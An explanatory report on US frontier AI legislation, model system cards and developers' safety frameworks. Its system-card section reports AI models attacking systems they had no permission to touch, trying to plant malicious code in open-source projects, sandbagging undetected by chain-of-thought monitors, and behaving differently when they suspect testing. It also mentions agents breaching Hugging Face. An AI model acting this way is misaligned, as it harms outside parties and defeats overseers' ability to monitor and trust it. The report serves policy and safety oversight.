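# Transparency documentation and frontier safety frameworks in US federal AI legislation

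## Background: frontier models, catastrophic risk and the absence of a federal statute

Developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in the United States publish two kinds of safety document. Model documentation describes a particular model's abilities, the tests the developer ran and the dangers those tests found. A frontier safety framework is a standing policy on how the developer will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risk from all its models. Developers began publishing both voluntarily, but California made them compulsory in September 2025 with a statute, SB 53. In *California's SB 53*, the Future of Privacy Forum calls it the first state law to target frontier AI safety specifically. New York and Illinois have since passed closely related laws.

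Congress has passed no comparable law. On 2 December 2026, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described states as regulating "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan House bill that would require the two documents under federal law and, in exchange, preempt some state law.

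### Which models the laws reach

These laws apply only to foundation models, which excludes most AI. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition covers the models behind ChatGPT and Claude but not a program that only reads mammograms.

Such a model gains its abilities through training, in which the developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through it and gradually adjusts the numbers that turn an input into an output. Those numbers, called the model weights, are in effect the finished product. Stolen weights have drawn lawmakers' attention because anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, or train it further until its safeguards are gone, and the original developer cannot switch that copy off.

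Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under both SB 53 and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a foundation model counts as a frontier model once its training compute passes 10^26 operations. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would need just under four months. Later training also counts, including fine-tuning (extra training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (training by reward), so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by stopping the first run early and completing the training as a "modification".

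Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, serves as a measure of danger because it is practical and no better measure is available. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, taking into account whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria, since a developer has to budget for it in advance. A test of dangerous capabilities would do badly, because the developer learns the result only after building the model.

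Compute thresholds are an imperfect proxy for risk because they measure the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability, so a dangerous model can fall below a fixed threshold. California's legislators acknowledged this in their findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The FRONTIER Act gives a Commerce Department official the power to raise the compute threshold as algorithms and hardware grow more efficient, but not to lower it. This protects developers whose ordinary models would cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper, but does not address dangerous models that fall below it.

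Company size is the other proxy for danger. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, on the theory that smaller firms should not have to do as much paperwork as large ones. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a developer can afford a compliance department, but a poor guide to danger, since a laboratory with rich investors and few customers can train a model as capable as any other. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this with a much lower revenue threshold and an added test of spending on AI, but a developer has to exceed both before the heavier duties apply, so one with almost no sales would still escape them.

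### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The documents are mostly about one thing, catastrophic risk, and the phrase has a much tighter meaning in law than in conversation. In SB 53 a risk has to pass several tests at once. It must be foreseeable and material. The model must contribute materially to the harm. The harm must amount to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. And it must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

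- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate text opens its definition of catastrophic risk with the same words as California's. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the FRONTIER Act's predecessor, a federal proposal from June 2026, used the same numerical limits. The FRONTIER Act keeps them. A developer that already understands California's definition would have little new to learn under a federal law.

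The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk differs little from the one in California's SB 53, but its addition of cyber weapons to the list of weapons is significant. If a criminal gang used a model to write the code for an attack on a power grid and directed every step, SB 53's weapons clause would not apply because it does not mention cyber weapons, and its cyberattack clause would not apply because humans were in charge. On a plain reading, California's definition would miss the case unless the model also evaded someone's control. The federal definition would cover it if the model gave help that was not publicly available.

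Both texts exclude information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The federal bill also excludes falls in share value from property damage.

The words "single incident" account for most of what the definition excludes. A chatbot that worsens the mental health of thousands of teenagers over two years produces no single incident. The same is true of hiring software that rejects qualified applicants, a million small frauds, and a gradual loss of jobs. Some of these harms may be larger in total than anything on the list. Other laws may deal with them, but a developer could leave them all out of its framework and still satisfy a duty that covers only catastrophic risk. The narrow definition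 probably makes agreement easier, since a legislator can oppose new rules on bias or on children's use of chatbots and still want developers to disclose whether their models could help someone make nerve agents.

### Promises and duties

A developer can bind itself more or less firmly, and much of the argument over federal law is about how firmly.

Voluntary commitments are the weakest constraint on AI companies. Under President Biden, leading companies agreed to promote "safe, secure, and transparent development" and to share details of their models with the government, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. A company that breaks such a commitment faces embarrassment but no penalty, and the public may not know the terms. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but the CBS News article *White House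 framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not released it.

A published promise is somewhat more enforceable. Federal consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers, and states have similar laws. If a developer tells the public that it tests every model for help with bioweapons before release but does not, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general may have a case. Proving it could be difficult, because an enforcer generally has to show that the claim would mislead a reasonable customer and matter to that customer's choices, and few customers open a long technical policy. The developer can also replace its policy with a weaker one and follow that instead.

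Under a statutory duty, developers no longer choose whether to make commitments. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework, or face civil penalties. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. California's legislators wrote in the findings that they acted because, although the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

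The statute sets the topics that the framework must cover, but the developer writes it and decides how much risk is too much and what to do when a model reaches that level. A statutory duty of this kind therefore largely binds the company to promises it drafted itself. Its value depends on how good those promises are and whether anyone competent checks them.

### The government's own testers

The federal body closest to that work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence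 (CAISSI), around the time President Trump told agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence" (Morales, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). The federal proposals of 2026 predate the second renaming and use the name CAISI.

Whatever its name, the center relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its activities as making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations that focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and helping industry with voluntary standards. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the center test models before release. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*,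 and developers often provided versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could assess the models' underlying capabilities.

In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions developed in partnership with the center. The questions are deliberately ambiguous because the same synthesis procedure might yield a useful compound or a harmful one. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the best of about 30 frontier models Scale tested answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. A developer's document might therefore truthfully report that its model detects hazardous requests without disclosing whether the model then answers them.

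The center is small for its job. The Associated Press puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In November, the Associated Press reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, although NIST's list of recent work includes at least one guidance document released under the center's new name. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become an informal boss to the center's staff. Critics fear that politics will affect the center's findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it more money and influence.

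No statute establishes the center, so a future administration could close it. The June proposal would have established it in statute, given it $100 million a year for three years, and put it in charge of overseeing frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act instead gives that oversight to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

### Where the federal bills stand

That June proposal, the Great American AI Act, was a discussion draft, which members of Congress circulate for comment before they file a bill. It has no bill number, and no committee can vote on it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026 and invited comments from industry, researchers, workers and the public, MeriTalk reported. As a single bill, the 269-page draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split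 it up by subject. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July. None had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The safety rules for frontier models went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July and its referral the same day to two House committees, Energy and Commerce, and Science. The committees may hold hearings, amend the bill and vote to send it on, but usually committees do nothing with a bill. To become law, it then has to pass the House and the Senate in identical form and get the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. In September, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

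The current two-year Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it under a new number in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold both chambers. Trahan is already reworking the text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes.

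The changes to preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, will probably matter most to whether he signs. The Office of Rep. Obernolte (2026) presented the original bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The new version would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Objections do not always follow party lines. At the debate that Keith covered, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, gave the sharpest criticism of a three-year freeze on state law.

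There is less disagreement about the documents themselves. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both the large developers and the safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits, and that this part of the debate could move quickly. He may be right, but agreeing that companies should publish something is easier than settling what they must publish, who checks it and which state laws the statute preempts. It is unclear whether both parties would accept a federal law based on duties to publish such documents and follow them.

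## Model documentation: what developers disclose about each model

The documents that developers publish with their models derive from two academic proposals of the late 2010s, neither of which had much to do with catastrophic risk. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that data sets used in machine learning come with a sheet listing their properties, as electronic components do. A datasheet records who collected the data, how they collected it and what uses it suits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, applied the idea to trained models. A model card is a short document giving a model's intended uses, test results and known limits.

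The model card template has a section for ethical considerations but, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out, no dedicated structure for safety evaluations or risk assessments. A developer could fill in every field without saying whether the model was tested for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a nerve agent.

System cards cover the same material at much greater length, and also describe the filters, monitoring and access rules around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, covers two products that are configurations of one model. Fable, the one for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A description of the model alone would be the same for both products and would miss the difference in the danger they pose to the public.

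| Document | Subject | Author | Timing | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A data set | Whoever assembled the data | With the data set | People deciding whether to use the data |
| Model card | One model | The developer | With the model | Engineers building on the model |
| System card | A model and its safeguards | The developer, often summarizing outside testers' work | Usually at launch, with later corrections | Safety researchers, journalists, large customers, officials |
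| Transparency report | A model, on topics fixed by statute | The developer, under a legal duty | At deployment | The public and enforcers |

Developers use these labels loosely, and what they include under them varies considerably. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared recent documents from Google, xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic and found major differences in scope, depth and structure. Its wider review of 100 model cards found technical categories in more than 90%, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. These figures measure only whether a topic appears, which is a low standard for disclosure.

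### A system card, part by part

OpenAI released its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the same day as the model. The card has 56 figures and 22 tables before its appendices, and most of its results compare Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

On HealthBench Professional, a public test of answers for clinicians, Astra scored 64.7 and Sol scored 60.5. OpenAI adjusts these scores for length, because longer answers tend to earn more points, and it publishes the size of the penalty. An outsider with access to the model could rerun this test, so the score is about as checkable as anything in the card. OpenAI revised Astra's health scores on 22 September after finding a misconfiguration. Outsiders can't check the claim that Astra makes fewer factual errors in the same way, because it comes from ChatGPT conversations that only OpenAI holds. The card has one general sentence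 on training data, which names no data set.

**Dangerous capabilities.** OpenAI's frontier safety framework requires stronger safeguards at two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, High means roughly that a model could help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI ran four tests for this and reports that Astra exceeded the warning line on three. One used 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. Human virologists averaged 22.1%, OpenAI set the warning line at 31%, and Astra scored 55.78%. SecureBio also tested Astra on virology and got 57.8% after excluding questions the model refused to answer, so OpenAI's result has some independent support.

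On a private set of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra got 63.33% right, below the 80% threshold. It also refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Counting refusals this way is a sensible precaution because a refusal can hide knowledge that a determined user might extract. But it makes one of the three "passes" depend on how refusals are counted, which readers can see only because OpenAI published both scores.

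Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests for the Critical level in biology, which concerns helping experts design novel threats. Three of the tests are new and use unpublished laboratory data. OpenAI set provisional thresholds for these three after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, so the public has to trust the company on both the scores and the thresholds.

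Keeping such data private makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to break in. However, private tests are harder for outsiders to check.

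OpenAI judged that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, a level it defines by attacks on hardened (well-defended) systems. Its main evidence is an exercise in which its own experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating system without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it broke the official release. OpenAI withholds the product names because the flaws may still be unfixed. In separate tests by Irregular, a security laboratory, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical finding therefore rests largely on OpenAI's own account. That account is fairly believable because the finding obliges the company to add costly safeguards, though a reputation for strong hacking ability probably has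 some marketing value too.

The alignment part covers whether the model stays within the limits its developer and users set. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking problems and planted a shortcut in nearby systems that they had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked those systems in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built its own simulation with a similar temptation. When the instructions left open whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, including by trying to insert malicious code into open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. AISI's setup differed from OpenAI's, and the model often wrote in its reasoning that the environment might be fake. Still, the gap between zero on OpenAI's test and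 12% on AISI's under the ambiguous instructions is large, and anyone who read only OpenAI's result would have gotten far too favorable a picture.

Like other reasoning models, Astra writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and OpenAI uses automated monitors to check that text for problems. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading only the chain of thought caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concludes that it would probably be unable to catch such underperformance reliably. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment doesn't measure how inclined it is to underperform on its own. The result still affects how to read the rest of the card, because a low score on a dangerous-capability test shows a lack of capability only if the model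 was trying, and OpenAI now has a weaker way to confirm that.

OpenAI's listed safeguards include refusal training, classifiers that block harmful output, monitoring for misbehaving agents, account bans, and special access for vetted researchers. SecureBio found that the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. Outsiders can test the public product for jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards), but they cannot inspect the classifiers or OpenAI's records of what the classifiers miss. Four private organizations hired to find jailbreaks found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's internal searches found new jailbreaks, which it says it has addressed.

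Naming outside testers makes OpenAI's card for Astra more credible, but those testers worked under tight limits. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days. It found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence either way. AISI could not complete its hands-on tests of whether Astra's behavior can be monitored. To its credit, OpenAI includes these reservations in the card, but unless the testers publish their own findings, readers have only OpenAI's summary.

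OpenAI's leadership decided, on the recommendation of an internal Safety Advisory Group, that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The group used a Safeguards Report that OpenAI summarizes in the card but has not published, because some of its details could help attackers. Outsiders can check a few of the scores and ask AISI, SecureBio, Apollo or Irregular about a few more, but they cannot trace how OpenAI concluded from the evidence that the safeguards were sufficient.

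### How much developers disclose overall

The broadest measurement of disclosure across the industry is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an annual scoring exercise. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators: 34 on what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its distribution and use. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough information. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the research team gathered public information on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

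The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle group, which averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a very good one.

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. Its sharp fall in 2025 is probably in part an artefact, because the team rewrote the indicators and added companies, including xAI, which scored 14. The 2024 rise was also partly artificial, because that was the first year in which companies could earn points by submitting new information directly to the team. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs published its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and withheld all three in 2025. Meta's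 score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Among the six companies that appear in every edition, Meta dropped from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI from second to fifth.

The overall score is of limited use for a law about catastrophic risk because only ten of the 100 indicators fall under the headings of risks and model mitigations. Others cover water consumption, the pay of data workers and the company's organization chart. A developer could therefore document its bioweapons testing very well and still score in the forties.

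Wan and colleagues report that companies generally disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for others to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Such overlap can inflate scores, so without that disclosure it is hard to interpret a result like Astra's perfect ExploitBench score.

### Late, missing and altered cards

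A model card is most useful on the day the model is released to the public, but developers have sometimes published one late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking an international safety pledge, but the pledge was voluntary and carried no penalty. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. OpenAI may well have been right, but a company that decides which of its models count as frontier models also decides which ones need a card. A compute threshold in a statute removes most of that discretion.

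Developers also change cards after publication. Six days after Astra's launch, when many people had presumably read the original card, OpenAI expanded its account of what the alignment tests could not establish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a changelog in which most entries are trivial, such as a score that moved from 70.7% to 70.6%, but one concerns the scope of a commitment. The card had described the commitment as covering "all future models" more capable than an earlier one. Four days after its first round of corrections, Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models". Anthropic says the edit restored the wording of the original commitment, which may be true, but the added word makes the promise narrower than the card had stated, and few people would probably have noticed the change without a public changelog.

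### Is disclosure worth requiring?

Supporters of disclosure argue that it lets outsiders catch what the company has missed or played down. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi compared that model's system card with the current version of Anthropic's framework. Anthropic described a change to its biological and chemical threat model as a clarification in the card but as a revision in the framework. Thezvi read the change as making the threshold strictly harder to reach, because help now counted only if it could replace scarce, world-class experts. Anthropic may have good reasons for the new definition, but he does not find them persuasive. He could dispute the change in public because Anthropic had published both documents.

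Disclosure should also allow comparison between companies. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that gathers reported test results from 35 developers in one place, but those results may not be comparable. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards generally can't be compared with Astra's, because its graders, data sets and policies keep changing. If one company's scores can't be compared across its own models, comparisons between rivals will be even less reliable, at least until developers agree on common methods.

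For legislation, model cards matter most as evidence in enforcement. In a deception case against a developer, a dated card shows what the company told the public, provided somebody has kept the old versions.

Critics answer that companies choose what to report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, gives the example of a developer that publishes results only for models with safeguards already in place. These models look less dangerous than they would after a jailbreak. The standard specifies what a report must contain so that readers can notice omissions, although it can do little about tests a company never ran. OpenAI went partway towards this kind of disclosure with Astra by reporting Critical-level biology scores for a version trained not to refuse.

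A harder objection is that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. OpenAI tried to address this in a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew 34 flags for serious misbehavior against Sol's 73. When OpenAI removed every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. That check is reasonable, but it catches only cases where a model writes down its suspicion, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra's written reasoning has become less informative. Test awareness makes a card's results weaker evidence, but it is not much of a reason to keep them secret, since the public knows about the problem largely because developers and their testers disclosed it.

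Another worry is that disclosure could help attackers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that detailed test transcripts might reveal hazardous information, and suggests redacting what is not essential to the results or restricting who can see the riskiest reports. OpenAI did both with Astra, keeping its bioweapon scenarios out of the card but showing them to selected outside experts. These measures deprive the public of much of what it would need to judge the safeguards, and they let the developer choose who sees the withheld material.

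Hardly anyone reads these documents, though that may matter less than it seems, because a few competent readers can inform everyone else. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* skipped the advertised improvements and told a general business audience that the model had become harder to monitor. But most people will learn about a card from a summary, and the developer usually writes the first one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) condenses the Astra card into seven points and includes the bad news about monitoring. Its paragraph on alignment matches the card's almost word for word but omits the closing sentence, which warns that evaluation awareness limits what the results can show.

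## Frontier safety frameworks: what developers commit themselves to do

A frontier safety framework sets rules for a developer's future conduct, including for models not yet trained, whereas a system card reports on one model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives the evidence that the model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, but the definition of "Critical" and what OpenAI has committed to do when a model reaches that level are in its framework. Someone who read only the card would see a worrying result but could not tell whether OpenAI was supposed to act on it.

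### How a framework works

Anthropic's rules on chemical and biological weapons illustrate the steps. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July starts from the danger that someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree uses a model to make a known weapon. This detail helps testers know what to look for. An amateur needs patient troubleshooting, while a well-funded weapons program needs something closer to a world expert. Anthropic treats a model's use by such a program as a separate danger.

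The developer then sets a capability threshold. For the amateur, Anthropic's threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. For the well-funded team, it is the ability to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Neither threshold is numerical, and honest people could easily disagree about whether a model has passed it.

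Developers then test their models. They cannot run the real experiment, so they use substitutes, such as the virology questions in OpenAI's card, and try to leave a margin below the level they consider dangerous. The size of that margin is mostly guesswork. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold scale-up of the model. Reviewing that policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) conceded that its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind, and later versions dropped the number.

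When a model crosses the threshold, safeguards apply. To address the threat from amateurs, Anthropic promises classifiers that block dangerous answers, with exemptions for trusted users. It also promises rewards for people who report jailbreaks and security against theft of the model weights, since a stolen copy would run without the classifiers.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on the risk assessment and on any release that depends on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that competitors' models already pose. The two officers also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust.

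### Three rounds of voluntary promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the Biden White House that they would test models before release with outside help, protect model weights, share information about risks, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September. The promises set no risk threshold at which a company had to stop, so a company could keep every promise and still release a model that its own tests had found dangerous.

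METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed frameworks with thresholds in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies made an international pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), three of the sixteen already had detailed policies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

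Four more companies signed later. But in a 2025 edition of the study, written after the deadline, METR counted only twelve published policies, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had none on its list. They faced no formal penalty. No consequence of this pledge seems to have been much more severe than the letter British parliamentarians sent Google over its late Gemini model card.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Its terms deal more with how a company supervises itself than with how much risk is acceptable. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it carries no more penalty than the earlier two. Two months is too short to know whether the signatories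 will keep to it.

### Five companies' frameworks compared

The frameworks share an original design but now differ. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) stays fairly close to that design and sets capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) focuses on individual model behaviors instead. Meta applied its updated framework to Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026, and tested the model before and after adding safeguards.

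| Developer and version | Risks covered | How the framework sets limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Capability thresholds, each with a company plan and a stricter recommendation for the whole industry |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI that improves AI | High and Critical levels in each area |
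| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Misuse; misalignment and automated AI research | Capability levels that call for extra protections |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework (2026) | Frontier risks, with tests of alignment and resistance to attack alongside | Thresholds for deployment |
| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (June 2026) | Abuse; bad propensities, such as deceiving users; dual-use abilities, such as hacking | Tests of specific behaviors |

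Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, the one area in which OpenAI says one of its models has reached the top level. Anthropic restricts hacking by its public models, but this part of its policy doesn't require it to. Mass manipulation is another gap. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating it as a critical risk in April 2025. Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation to its framework five months later. The two companies reached opposite conclusions from much the same evidence, and neither needed outside approval to change its framework.

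OpenAI's framework has the strictest wording of the five on whether a developer must stop when a model crosses a threshold, while Anthropic's now requires a delay only in narrow circumstances. However, The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase, which OpenAI itself would judge.

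Internal use is a harder problem than release, because a model that helps build its successor can do damage even if no customer ever uses it. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analyzed publicly. This is better than no disclosure, but the model may have been in use for weeks by then. OpenAI's safeguards for Critical models apply during development. Google DeepMind promises to check for dangerous capability levels throughout a model's life, including before release.

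None of these frameworks requires much outside review. Anthropic's policy requires it only when the Trust asks for it, or when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. Google DeepMind involves outsiders "where required or appropriate". Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the April update an improvement, partly because it requires stronger security against insiders and well-funded criminals, but finds that the new governance section is thin and that the framework still depends on internal judgment.

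The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has reviewers grade companies across six domains. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led five domains, while OpenAI led in risk assessment because of its broader tests and its use of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades, and Mistral, which had signed the Seoul commitments, came last. The overall grade also covers technical research and governance, so it is only a rough guide to whose framework is best. But xAI's result does suggest that a company can have a framework that satisfies California's law, as xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) claims to, and still get a failing grade on safety.

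### What OpenAI did when Astra reached Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, because a system that can break into well-defended networks is dangerous even inside the company. At that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard. It had not yet specified them when it wrote the rule in April 2025.

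The rule became urgent in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and stopped many Astra and cybersecurity projects until they could meet a tougher security standard. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI also required a new form of monitoring, which uses roughly 20% more computing power, for its most capable training runs.

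The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model. OpenAI said this meant that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The release began two days later.

It is debatable whether this counts as the halt that the framework required. OpenAI stopped only some of its work, decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough, and was rewriting the framework at the time. Still, a company that regarded its framework as public relations would hardly have held up its largest training run and accepted a 20% surcharge on computing. The threshold seems to have changed what OpenAI did, but the Hugging Face attack also gave it reason to act this way, and outsiders cannot separate the two effects.

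A developer can still release a model that it rates Critical. In November OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla classed as high severity. Defenders benefit from such findings. The safety of GPT-6 Cyber depends mainly on how well OpenAI chooses its customers, whereas the public version of Astra relies on refusals and monitoring.

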